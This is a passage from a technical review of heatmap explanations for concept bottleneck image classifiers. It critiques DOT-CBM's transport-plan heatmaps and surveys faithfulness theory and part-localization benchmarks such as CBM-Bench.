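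| Head | 0.048 | 0.352 | 0.4 |
| Bark | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The columns already have the right totals, so the algorithm stops after one step. The "striped wing" column is that concept's inversion heatmap, and its brightest patch is the wing. The bark's value is about twice the head's, even though the head matches "striped wing" slightly better. This is because all of the bark's 0.2 has to go to some concept, whereas the head's share can go to another concept that matches it much better.

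### The two priors

The amounts θ and γ are called priors because DOT-CBM fixes them before it solves the transport problem. In most applications they are uniform, but Xie and colleagues use them to counter the regular pairings in the data.

For the patches, θ is the softmax of the saliencies, which is the exponential of each saliency divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Foreground patches get more mass to send, which discourages matching concepts to the background.

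For the concepts, the prior penalises those that often occur with others. For concept j and every concept k on the list, DOT-CBM computes the share of the classes with j that also have k. The sum of these shares is rⱼ, and the printed formula for the prior is

γ = 1 − softmax(r)

This formula can't be used as it stands. A softmax over 400 concepts sums to 1, so the γ values sum to 399, but the patches have a total mass of only 1. Dividing γ by 399 would make the totals match but leave little of the penalty. At most one softmax value can exceed 0.5, so all concepts but one would receive masses within a factor of two of each other.

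### The concept score

The printed score of concept j is

score = σ(1 − minimum over patches i of qᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Training compares these scores with the class-level labels, and a linear class head then predicts the class from them. Since the score involves a minimum and a sigmoid, the heatmaps don't add up to the class score as the maps of an averaging CBM do. They are maps of single concepts, which a reader has to combine with the class head's weights to judge which region drove the class prediction.

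### Results on part detection and accuracy

Xie and colleagues tested the heatmaps by turning them into boxes around object parts. They kept the region where the heat exceeded 60% of the map's peak and drew the smallest rectangle around it. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two cover together. The supplement instead describes keeping the highest 60% of all values. On a grid of 324 patches, that would keep 194, and the rectangle around them would usually cover most of the photograph, so the rule in the main paper is more plausible.

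The scores below are mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many predicted boxes are correct with how many true parts they find. CoopCBM, the best of the five earlier designs in the comparison, has a training loss that resembles DOT-CBM's penalty on similar concepts.

| Dataset | Plain CBM | CoopCBM | DOT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 27.0 | 45.2 | 53.5 |
| PartImageNet | 26.9 | 41.2 | 50.1 |
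| RIVAL-10 | 26.8 | 43.8 | 50.9 |
| PASCAL-Part | 17.3 | 35.8 | 44.2 |

DOT-CBM leads CoopCBM by between 7 and 9 points on all four datasets. However, the heatmaps of the earlier models came from Grad-CAM, while those of DOT-CBM came from its transport plan. The comparison therefore changes both the model and the mapping method, and Alshami and colleagues' results show that the mapping method alone can make a large difference. A Grad-CAM map of DOT-CBM's scores would have helped to separate the two effects, but Xie and colleagues report none.

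The supplement tests two of the earlier models with Rollout, a method that combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers. They reached 40.6 and 42.4 on CUB, compared with 39.3 and 40.2 with Grad-CAM. The lead is therefore not specific to Grad-CAM, though CoopCBM is missing from this test.

The choice of concepts affected the boxes more than the choice between these two methods did. In the supplement, DOT-CBM's part detection score on CUB fell from 53.5 to 40.3 when it used the concept list from LaBo, an earlier CBM for which a language model wrote separate concepts for each class. Accuracy hardly changed, from 85.4% to 84.7%. Xie and colleagues point out that each class's concepts on that list always occur together. With class-level labels, nothing then teaches the model which patch belongs to which concept. A smaller list written by people gave better boxes (48.2) than LaBo's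 list but lower accuracy (80.9%).

DOT-CBM reached 85.4% classification accuracy on CUB, compared with 82.1% for CoopCBM. It also led by about one percentage point on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, and came a close third on a set of animal photographs. All the models compared used the same concepts and the same kind of pretrained image network.

### Which components matter

Xie and colleagues measured each component's contribution by training versions without some of them. The version without transport matches patches and concepts by a dot product. Overlap here is the average shared area of predicted and true boxes, divided by the area they cover together.

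| Transport | Priors | Disentanglement | CUB accuracy | CUB overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 80.92% | 0.41 |
| Yes | No | No | 81.75% | 0.49 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 84.92% | 0.61 |
| No | No | Yes | 82.10% | 0.58 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 85.39% | 0.66 |

Transport alone improves overlap by 0.08 and accuracy by less than a point. Adding the priors improves overlap by a further 0.12 and accuracy by more than three points. Disentanglement without transport does better than transport alone on both measures, but its accuracies on all four classification datasets are identical to CoopCBM's in the main comparison, so that row may be CoopCBM's result rather than a separate experiment.

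The priors matter even more when the background changes. Xie and colleagues used a segmentation model to cut out the birds in CUB and placed them on coloured backgrounds. In training, each species appeared on its own colour 80% of the time. The rate was also 80% in one test set, but 30% in another.

| Model | Usual colours | Shifted colours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 86.9% | 27.7% |
| LaBo | 85.3% | 39.4% |
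| DOT-CBM without the priors | 86.5% | 36.9% |
| DOT-CBM with the priors | 87.2% | 49.7% |

Without the priors, DOT-CBM does worse than LaBo, which has no transport step. The gain in robustness therefore comes from giving the model the foreground's location in advance. Even with the priors, accuracy drops by 37.5 points, so the model still relies heavily on the background colour. The pattern was the same on a dataset of dog photographs, where accuracy on shifted colours was 52.4% with the priors, 40.8% without them and 41.7% for LaBo.

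### Heat for an absent concept

Xie and colleagues write that the inversion heatmap shows "the most influential image region contributing to the concept predictions". This is true only if the heat follows what the concept score depends on, and the model's equations give several reasons to doubt that it does.

Every concept's column must add up to γⱼ, whether or not the concept is in the picture. In the small problem above, replace "red crown" with "webbed feet", which the woodpecker lacks, and let it match all three patches equally badly. The first rescaling of the rows now gives column totals of 0.70 and 0.30 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, so the algorithm has to go back and forth a few times. It ends with this plan:

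| Patch | Cost to "striped wing" | Cost to "webbed feet" | Heat for "striped wing" | Heat for "webbed feet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.314 | 0.086 |
| Head | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| Bark | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.147 |

The heatmap for "webbed feet" has a bright spot on the head, and the rule of 0.6 of the peak would produce a box there, although the head resembles webbed feet no more than the wing or the bark does. The head is bright because "striped wing" takes most of the wing's amount, which leaves the head to supply much of what "webbed feet" must receive. The map for "striped wing" has also changed, from 0.352 to 0.314 on the wing, although the photograph and the costs for that concept are the same. A concept's heatmap thus depends on which other concepts are on the list.

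The fixed totals also mean that a heatmap can't show how well a concept matches the image overall. Suppose all three costs for "webbed feet" fell from 0.9 to 0.1, as they might for a duck. Every permitted plan sends exactly 0.5 to that concept, so the total cost of every plan falls by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The best plan and the heatmap therefore stay the same. The heatmap depends only on how a concept's costs differ between patches. A user would have to check the concept scores first and consult heatmaps only for concepts that score high. That precaution doesn't help when the model wrongly gives an absent concept a high score, which is a case where a user would particularly want an explanation.

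### Heat from the saliency prior

The row totals also constrain the heatmaps, because the heatmaps of all the concepts always sum to θ, the saliency prior, which DINOv2 determines before any concept is involved. No concept can have more heat at patch i than θᵢ, so a patch with almost no saliency is dark in every heatmap.

The prior puts most of the heat on the bird for any concept. For a bird concept, this is usually what a viewer wants to see, but it makes heat on the bird weak evidence that the model found the concept there. The patch vectors may still contain information from the background, since the transformer mixes the patches before the transport step. The supplement shows how strongly the prior affects the maps. Computing the prior with Rollout instead of the usual attention-based saliency raised part detection on CUB from 53.5 to 56.2.

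In *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026) criticise DOT-CBM for depending on this prior, which they expect to work poorly on images unlike the pretraining data. DOT-CBM's results on the scene dataset Places365, where the background often identifies the class, fit that concern. Its accuracy there was 44.1%, and the supplement reports that this rose to 47.2% when the image network was adapted to the task using the task's labels. Their other objection, that transport takes a lot of computation, has less support. In the supplement's measurements, the transport step and the priors account for only about 2% of the model's computation.

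Finding the object is also a different task from finding its parts. Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, built a CBM that suppresses the background and starts its search for each part from that part's average position in the training images. Without further guidance, the model named 86.4% of the birds correctly, but the patch with the most attention was at the right part in only 8.0% of cases. Adding a loss term that pulled attention towards labelled part positions raised that figure to 70.4%. DOT-CBM's saliency prior can't distinguish a wing from a head, but the model separates parts through its comparison with text and its disentanglement losses, so its heatmaps needn't fail in the same way.

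### Whether the heatmap matches the score

The most serious difficulty is that the score formula keeps only the patch with the smallest product of heat and cost, qᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ. A patch that matches the concept well has a low cost but a lot of heat, so a patch that matches badly, with a high cost but very little heat, can have the smaller product. For example, a patch with q = 0.30 and d = 0.2 has a product of 0.06, while one with q = 0.01 and d = 0.9 has a product of 0.009. The second patch sets the score, even though it is almost black on the heatmap. The same thing happens in the first hand-solved problem, where the products for "striped wing" are 0.070 at the wing, 0.038 at the head and 0.090 at the bark, so the score comes from the head, which is the darkest patch.

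Cuturi's form of the solution explains why this is common. Apart from the multipliers, the product is d × exp(−d / ε), which rises until d reaches ε and then falls, so it is small for both nearly perfect and very poor matches. The saliency prior makes this worse because a background patch with a θᵢ close to zero has a product close to zero for every concept. Such a patch would therefore set many of the scores, which the prior is meant to prevent.

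The formula also restricts the scores to a very narrow range. A concept's total heat is at most 1 and is spread over 324 patches, so at least one patch has heat of at most 1/324. Since the cost is at most 2, the smallest product of heat and cost is at most 2/324, or about 0.0062. Every score therefore lies between σ(0.9938) = 0.7298 and σ(1) = 0.7311. A model with such scores couldn't learn to give 1 to the concepts labeled as present and 0 to the others.

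DOT-CBM is accurate and robust to new backgrounds, so its working code very likely computes the score differently from the printed formula. The supplement does not correct the formula, and there appears to be no public code for the model to check. These objections therefore apply to the printed formula and not necessarily to the model that produced the results.

Whether the heatmap is faithful depends on what the code does instead. It may take the smallest cost dᵢⱼ and ignore the heat. Scores could then range from 0.27 to 0.73, and a concept would count as present if any patch matched it well. The transport plan, and therefore the heatmap, would play no part in computing the score. The heatmap's brightest patch might often be the best match, but the saliency prior and competition from other concepts could make another patch brightest.

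The score could also be an average of the costs, weighted by the heat. In the problem with the absent concept, this average is 0.43 for "striped wing" and 0.90 for "webbed feet", so it separates the two properly. The heat would then be each patch's weight in the score, which is much closer to what Xie and colleagues claim for it. But covering a patch would not only remove its term from the average. The model would also have to solve the transport problem again, which could change the heat at all the other patches.

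### Letting the totals vary

In *Bridging Vision and Language Concepts through Optimal Transport Semantic Flow* (2026), Zhang, Dong and colleagues criticize ordinary transport for its fixed totals. They argue that because absent concepts must receive something, the plan contains "hallucinated correspondences" and background patches are matched arbitrarily. Their model, OTF-CBM, uses unbalanced transport, which replaces the strict totals with penalties for departing from them. A concept that fits nothing can then receive less than its share, and a background region can send less. The model also groups similar patches into regions and raises the transport cost of regions that look like background.

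OTF-CBM learns the transport cost from images with labelled parts instead of assuming that cosine distance is the right one. It searches for a cost whose best plan reproduces the labelled matches. The learned cost scored 0.82 and cosine distance 1.83 on a measure of how far the plan departs from those matches. This improvement requires part labels, which DOT-CBM doesn't need.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues report 89.9% accuracy on CUB for OTF-CBM, compared with 85.4% for DOT-CBM. When they replaced the backgrounds with randomly coloured noise, OTF-CBM scored 82.0% and DOT-CBM 67.5%. The earlier 49.7% came from a test with species-specific colours, so it isn't comparable with the 67.5%. The two models differ in several components. In a step-by-step comparison on CUB, ordinary transport raised a plain CBM from 78.3% to 80.3%, and the version with variable totals, regions and the background penalty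 reached 84.3%.

OTF-CBM uses its transport plan only during training. The plan pairs regions with concepts, and another network learns from these pairs to predict the direction from a region's vector to a matching concept's vector. For a new photograph, the model measures how well the predicted direction from each region agrees with the true direction to each concept, then averages a concept's highest agreement values to get its score. A heatmap of the transport plan would therefore show a calculation that the model doesn't use to score a new photograph. The agreement values enter the score directly, so a heatmap of them would be a fully built-in map, with values for regions rather than single patches.

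## What theory says a heatmap can and cannot establish

A built-in map can add up exactly to the concept score, but its terms are feature vectors. Reading it as a map of the photograph assumes that the vector at each location describes the pixels there. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) make this assumption in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* when they describe ProtoPNet, the prototype network that ProtoCBM is modelled on. ProtoPNet's similarity maps can be enlarged over the photograph only because the network supposedly preserves spatial relations.

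### Position in the grid and position in the image

A convolutional layer computes each feature vector from a small neighbourhood in the previous layer, often 3 by 3 locations. Each further layer widens the receptive field, so a vector in a late layer can depend on much of the photograph. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) disconnected the lower 9 of the 14 rows in the last grid of a VGG16-type network. This stopped the network from using the bottom 24% of the image. The figure would have been 64% if each grid row depended only on the matching rows of the image, but the five remaining grid rows together depended on the entire top 76%.

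In a vision transformer, a patch can use information from any other patch in a single layer. For each patch, the layer multiplies all the patch vectors by a learned matrix, averages the results using that patch's attention weights, which add up to 1, and adds the average to the patch's own vector.

A simple example has two patches, a wing and a head, each with one number for stripes and one for red. The wing starts at (0.2, 0) because its stripes are faint, and the head starts at (0, 1). Birds with red crowns usually have striped wings, so the learned matrix in this example turns each unit of red into a unit of stripes and discards the rest. The wing puts a weight of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on the head, which adds 0.8 × 1 to its initial stripes number of 0.2, giving 1.0. The head puts 0.8 on the wing and 0.2 on itself, so its stripes number rises from 0 to 0.2. The "striped wing" map shows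 these two new stripes numbers, and the concept score is their average, 0.6.

Suppose another network is identical except that each patch puts all its attention weight on itself. The wing stays at 0.2 and the head rises to 1.0, so the average is again 0.6. The table shows the effect of removing a part by setting its patch to zero at the start, with the attention weights held fixed.

| Photograph | Mixing network: wing, head | Local network: wing, head | Score in both |
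|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Head removed | 0.2, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Wing removed | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.0, 1.0 | 0.5 |

The two networks give the same score for every possible photograph, and both maps add up exactly to that score, yet the maps are opposites. The local network's map correctly shows that most of the score depends on the head. The mixing network's map is bright on the wing, where a viewer would want it, even though removing the wing lowers the score by only 0.1.

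Large trained transformers do store information in image patches unrelated to it. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of the patch vectors in a large DINOv2 model were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers mostly came from uniform background. A simple classifier trained to name the CUB species from one randomly chosen patch vector was right 84.9% of the time with an outlier and 18.6% with an ordinary patch. Outliers were worse for recovering the patch's own position and pixels. A bright background patch in a heatmap could therefore mean that the prediction uses information about the bird stored in that patch's vector.

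*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) moves outliers to arbitrary positions by intervening on a small set of neurons. DOT-CBM also takes its patches from DINOv2, though Darcet and colleagues saw outliers only in the three largest of six model sizes.

Even a correctly placed heatmap leaves open which property of the pixels mattered. If it highlights a bird's head, the model may have responded to a red crown or to a compression artefact. Two experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues show this. In the first, they added faint noise to bird photographs until ProtoPNet matched a head prototype to the bird's stomach, while still naming the species correctly. Their experiments are sometimes cited as evidence of the displacement described above, but the noise was only in the patches involved, so no information had to travel across the image. In the second, they trained on photographs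 in which half the species had heavy JPEG compression. When test images of those species lacked the compression, their similarity to the prototypes dropped sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same.

Several methods make locations in the feature grid correspond more closely to regions of the image. In a network with small receptive fields, a grid location can't use distant pixels. ProtoCBM instead trains the last layer to have the same pattern of similarities between locations as an early layer. This helps but doesn't guarantee the correspondence, because rotating all of an image's feature vectors together leaves their similarities unchanged. If the rotation depended on the crown, the crown could still alter a concept's map everywhere.

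For transformers, Darcet and colleagues add "registers", extra vectors that belong to no patch and can store global information, and the outliers disappear. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, note that registers may not be enough at larger scales and trace the problem to patches reading from the vector that summarises the whole image. They prove that in a simplified transformer, if every patch puts at least a weight ε on that vector, each layer multiplies the relative gap between patches and summary by at most 1 − ε/2. With ε = 0.1, at most 29% of the gap is left after 24 layers. Blocking this route in a trained DINOv2 model cut the average length of the outliers by 76%. However, patches can still read from one another, and the mixing network needed only that.

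The argument from position shows only that a heatmap can highlight the expected region while the prediction depends on some other region. How much a particular model mixes information between patches has to be measured.

### Concepts that predict one another

A model may also look in the wrong place because its labels never require it to look in the right one. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a theorem about this. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and call a value of one of them, such as "red crown present", a clue. There are s clues to a further concept. Each holds in at least a share β of the images, and when it holds, it gives the right value for the further concept with probability at least 1 − α. Then some predictor that uses only the known concepts has

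error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

The proof constructs the predictor, which checks the clues in order and bases its output on the first one that holds. If none holds, it outputs "absent". The α accounts for mistakes made by following a clue, and (1 − β)^s accounts for the images in which no clue holds.

Suppose the target is "striped wing" and each clue holds in 30% of images and is right 95% of the time. With three clues the bound is 0.05 + 0.7³ = 0.39, which is too high to be useful. With ten it is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ = 0.078, so a predictor could be right about striped wings in more than 92% of photographs without using any pixels from the wing. If the known concepts are wrong at a rate δ, Raman and colleagues add δ to the bound.

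The theorem's proof multiplies the probabilities that each clue fails, which assumes that the clues are independent, but the theorem doesn't state this assumption. Suppose all ten clues hold in the same 30% of images, and half the birds in the other 70% have striped wings. No rule based on the clues can do better than chance on those 70%, so the error is at least 0.35, far above the theorem's bound of 0.078. A safer bound, which doesn't require independence, is sα plus the share of images in which no clue holds, but it is much weaker when there are many clues.

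Rare concepts also make the bound look more impressive than it is. Suppose a target is absent in 90% of images, about the average for CUB, and three other concepts are equally rare and independent of it and of each other. "Absent" is then a clue with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, and the bound is 0.1 + 0.1³ = 0.101. But always answering "absent" already gives an error of 0.1. The bound shows a real shortcut only when it is well below the error of such a constant answer.

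The central point holds despite these corrections, and CUB's class-level labels strengthen it. If 111 of the 112 concepts are enough to tell the species apart, they determine the remaining one exactly. A low concept error on CUB is therefore very weak evidence that a concept score comes from the right part of the bird.

The theorem shows that a shortcut exists, but not that training finds it. Only images where the clue does not match the concept can push a model away from the shortcut. If a clue appears in 30% of images and is wrong in 5% of those, such mismatches make up 1.5% of all images, or about 177 photographs in a collection the size of CUB. Raman and colleagues recommend data with more varied combinations of concepts. They also mask and replace parts of images to test whether trained models take the shortcut.

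### Tests with randomized models

A heatmap that describes a model should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

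Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which uses it for fine detail. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. This matters for CBMs because Guided Grad-CAM placed heat far more accurately than the other methods in Alshami and colleagues' comparison. The edges of a bird's parts tend to lie on those parts whatever the model has learned, so a map that traces edges could do well in that comparison.

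In the Integrated Gradients heatmaps, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost. Users who look only at the size of the values would miss the change.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to ranking methods by randomization tests. A method that returns pure noise does extremely well on these tests, since two noise maps never resemble each other. A good method should keep some of its map when the upper layers are randomized. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake, the lake should stay dark however random the upper layers are. When Binder and colleagues blurred image regions and recorded how the class probability changed, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP did much better than the gradient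 methods that lead in the randomization tests.

Passing doesn't prove faithfulness either, as Grad-CAM shows. Grad-CAM gives each feature a single weight for the whole grid, even if later layers use that feature in one place and ignore it in another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this puts heat on regions that can't affect the output, for an untrained network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the image. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected heat is positive wherever the ignored half isn't black. Grad-CAM maps for the trained VGG16-type network described above also highlighted parts of the bottom 24% of the image, which could not affect its output.

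This error can occur in designs that have fully connected layers after the grid, such as those of Furby and colleagues, but not in a CBM that averages its grid and then applies one linear layer. In such a CBM, each feature has the same weight everywhere in the grid.

Built-in maps pass the weight test almost automatically, because their values are a concept's weights multiplied by the feature vectors, so random weights give a different map. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports this change for HiT, a transformer with built-in patch maps. But the mixing network above would pass as easily as the local one, since the test doesn't measure where the information in the feature vectors came from.

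### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

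For a sufficiently flexible class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks, no rule based only on the attributions can do better than guessing at whether the output rises, falls or stays the same when one feature changes within a fixed distance of its present value. If such a rule detects sensitive models with probability at least 0.9 in every case, it also wrongly flags some insensitive model with probability at least 0.9. The result also requires the baseline to extend outside the range of changes in question, as a black image normally does.

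An attribution that satisfies completeness does not establish how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input network whose output rises by 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Completeness requires the attribution to equal that full change, so it is 1, although small changes at 2 have no effect. The attribution would also be 1 if the output rose steadily from 0 to 1 and would keep rising with a larger input, or if it peaked at a value of 2 halfway between the baseline and the input and was still falling when it reached 1 at the input.

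The theorem covers the worst case over all models in the class, and attributions might be more reliable for a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small networks on three image datasets and tested whether attributions to single pixels predicted the effect of changing them. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance, but so did gradients and the other local methods. The experiment used class scores and individual pixels, so it doesn't measure how well a heatmap identifies a whole wing. Gradients are guaranteed to predict the effect of small enough changes, and for a linear model the attributions recover its behaviour exactly.

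That last exception is the one that matters for CBMs. If a model averages its grid and scores each concept with one linear layer, the concept score is a linear function of the feature vectors, so the map gives the exact effect of any change to a vector, however large. The same holds for the class score if the class head is linear and no sigmoid comes between it and the concept scores. The theorem therefore does not apply to a linear read-out, as long as the question is about feature vectors.

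It gives no such assurance for questions about pixels. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to built-in maps here either, because it covers methods whose result depends only on the model's outputs and the baseline, whereas the mixing and local networks have identical outputs and opposite maps. Even though the theorem doesn't cover these maps, someone who sees only one of them still can't tell how painting over the crown would change the score.

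Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to change the input and run the model again, many times if necessary. For ten pixels and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. That takes a lot of computation, but editing a few labelled bird parts takes far fewer runs than searching through pixel values.

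### When no single region is the answer

Some concepts, such as a bird's size or overall shape, have no region of their own. Both depend on the bird's whole outline, and size also depends on its surroundings. Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as a minimal set of features that fully predicts it. For a global concept, they take this region to be the entire image, so every predictor respects locality by definition, and they leave such concepts out of their study. A heatmap spread over the whole bird may be right for "large" but would be suspicious for "wing pattern".

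Their definition also has trouble with local concepts that always occur together. If every red-crowned bird in the data has striped wings and no other bird does, the crown's pixels also fully predict "striped wing". The wing is the proper region only because of what the words mean, and a training set doesn't include that information unless someone marks the region or adds birds that have one feature but not the other.

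One region can provide evidence for many concepts, such as the colour, shape and pattern of a wing. Suppose a wing adds 1.05 to the woodpecker's class score through "striped wing" and subtracts 1.05 through "brown wing". A class heatmap that sums over concepts shows no contribution from the wing, and removing the wing leaves the class score unchanged. Both concept scores still depend on the wing, and a user who corrected either one would change the prediction.

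Redundant evidence causes a different problem. If the model takes the maximum of the map and both visible wings match equally well, covering one wing has no effect, but covering both lowers the score. Either wing alone is enough, so neither is necessary, and a heatmap that divides the credit equally is as defensible as one that picks a single wing. Bilodeau and colleagues mention an earlier method that handles such cases by showing several minimal changes to one image, each of which alters the output.

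The question of which region drove a prediction has a definite answer only once we specify the score, the region and what replaces it. For example, we can replace the left wing with plain feathers, run the model again and measure how far the "striped wing" score falls. Using a black or blurred patch instead would be a different test and may give a different result.

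## Tests that compare heatmaps with labelled parts

Another way to test a model is to draw its heatmap for a concept such as "striped wing" and check whether the highlighted area is on the wing. This takes less work than editing the photograph because it needs only a model, a method for drawing heatmaps and a dataset in which people have labelled the parts, such as CUB. Several groups have ranked CBM designs this way.

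### Measures of agreement

For their concept trustworthiness score, Huang and colleagues use only the heatmap's peak. They enlarge the heatmap to the size of the image and centre a box of 90 by 90 pixels on its highest value. If the labelled part lies inside the box, the map scores a hit. For each concept they compute

score = hits / images that contain the concept

and then average over the concepts, so a rare concept counts as much as a common one.

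The energy pointing game, which Alshami and colleagues use in CBM-Bench, takes all the heat into account. It needs a mask, which marks every pixel of the part, and computes

energy = positive heat inside the mask / positive heat in the whole image

The part detection test for DOT-CBM instead compared a rectangle around the hottest region with the true rectangle around the part.

These measures can disagree about the same map. Suppose an image has 100 locations and the wing covers ten of them. One heatmap has a value of 1.0 on the wing and 0.9 everywhere else. Its peak is on the wing, so it scores a hit, but its energy is 10 / (10 + 81) = 0.11, barely above the 0.10 of an even map. With a cut-off at 60% of the peak, the rectangle covers the whole image. Another heatmap has 1.0 on the wing, 1.1 at one distant background location and zero elsewhere. Its energy is 10 / 11.1 = 0.90, but its peak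 misses the wing, and the rectangle stretches to include the distant location.

### The early studies

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues judged such maps by eye, using photographs for which both a jointly and an independently trained CBM had predicted the concept correctly. The "wing pattern" maps spread over the whole bird. They also drew "leg color" maps with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. None of the three methods highlighted the leg. So a CBM can predict a concept correctly without producing the map a person would expect. However, Margeloiu and colleagues showed only a handful of birds and didn't count how often the maps missed the right part.

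Furby and colleagues found the same spread over the bird when they applied LRP to four CBMs, with the eyes often among the hottest spots. For a photograph of a Bewick's wren, their independent and sequential models gave "brown crown" and "pointed wings" almost identical scores, 0.9973 and 0.9980, and the maps also looked alike. They think the models probably predict different concepts from the same features. They suspect this is because the labels are class-level, so a model can get both concepts right by recognising the species.

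CUB marks each part with a point, not an outline, so Furby and colleagues also measured the distance from the heatmap's peak to that point. In images 299 pixels wide, the distance averaged about 100 pixels with LRP, about the same with plain gradients, and about a third more with Integrated Gradients. Always choosing the centre of the image might have done as well. The centre is on average 114 pixels from a random point, and it is probably closer than that to most bird parts, because photographers tend to put the bird near the middle.

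### A benchmark across networks

Huang and colleagues were the first to compare several CBM designs on several networks. They cropped each CUB photograph to the bird so that the parts would be far enough apart for the box to separate them. The table gives their percentage scores for five of the eight networks they tested. The ResNets and the DenseNet are convolutional networks, and DeiT and Swin are vision transformers.

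| Model | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | DeiT-S | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 21.1 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| Label-free CBM | 32.3 | 28.1 | 31.6 | 14.4 | 12.0 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 36.9 | 40.1 | 46.4 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| ProtoCBM, prototypes only | 43.2 | 47.2 | 45.9 | 34.5 | 30.2 |
| ProtoCBM, all training terms | 70.5 | 67.6 | 70.2 | 46.3 | 42.4 |

Some of these scores are no better than chance. In an image 224 pixels wide, the usual size for these networks, the box covers 16% of the area. A box around a random peak would contain a randomly placed part about 13% of the time. The plain CBM scored between 11.7 and 13.7 on the three transformers in the benchmark.

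ProtoCBM scores 40 points higher than the plain CBM on average over the eight networks, but not all of that lead comes from using better evidence. About 10 points come from the training term that moves the centres of the heatmaps. The benchmark scores those same heatmaps, so the term can raise the result while barely changing what the concept score depends on.

Huang and colleagues also used ProtoCBM's built-in heatmaps for that model but made the heatmaps for all the other models with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. They chose Grad-CAM++ because it gave those models their best scores, but the comparison still changes both the model and the heatmap method at once.

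The paper's own table only partly supports its explanation that earlier CBMs scored low because average pooling mixes up the regions. Post-hoc CBMs also work from averaged features, yet on DenseNet-121 the post-hoc CBM scored slightly higher than ProtoCBM did with prototypes alone.

### CBM-Bench

Alshami and colleagues published a broader comparison in November 2026. They trained six CBMs with concept labels, including a plain CBM, a CEM and three models with hard scores. All six used the same ResNet-50 network and were trained on three datasets. Two of these, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, contain photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects, with masks for parts such as "fish tail" or "left ear".

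Concept accuracy was at least 95% except for Minimal CBM, which reached 72% on CUB and 77% on Pascal-Part. The table below shows the range of energies across the six models. The last column shows the energy of a completely even heatmap, which equals the average share of the image that the masks cover, calculated from the mask sizes that Alshami and colleagues list.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient | Even heatmap |
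|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.26–0.40 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.22–0.29 | 0.12 |
| PartImageNet | 0.11–0.17 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.07 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.06–0.07 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.05 |

On Pascal-Part, the Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient maps were hardly better than a uniform map. For Grad-CAM, part of the reason is low resolution. The last grid of a ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 cells, each covering about 2% of the image, and 46 of the 89 Pascal-Part concepts have an average mask smaller than one cell. A left eye covers about 0.35% of the image, so even a map that highlighted only the correct cell would have an energy of roughly 0.17. But the other two methods work at pixel level and did little or no better, so the coarse grid can't be the whole explanation.

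The CUB scores may only measure whether the heat falls on the bird, rather than on the right part. Alshami and colleagues list the mask size of each part for the other two datasets, but only list masks of whole birds for CUB. If they used those masks, an energy of 0.28 means that 72% of the heat was off the bird, and even a perfect 1.0 wouldn't show that the heat for "striped wing" was on the wing. The drop in scores from CUB to the other datasets would also come largely from the smaller targets.

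Alshami and colleagues also measured whether a concept's heatmap highlights the same kind of thing in every photograph, which they call semantic coherence. For each photograph, they average DINOv2's feature vectors over the image, weighted by the heatmap. A concept's coherence is the average cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of photographs that show the concept. The six models scored 46% to 52% on CUB, 42% to 45% on PartImageNet and 34% to 40% on Pascal-Part.

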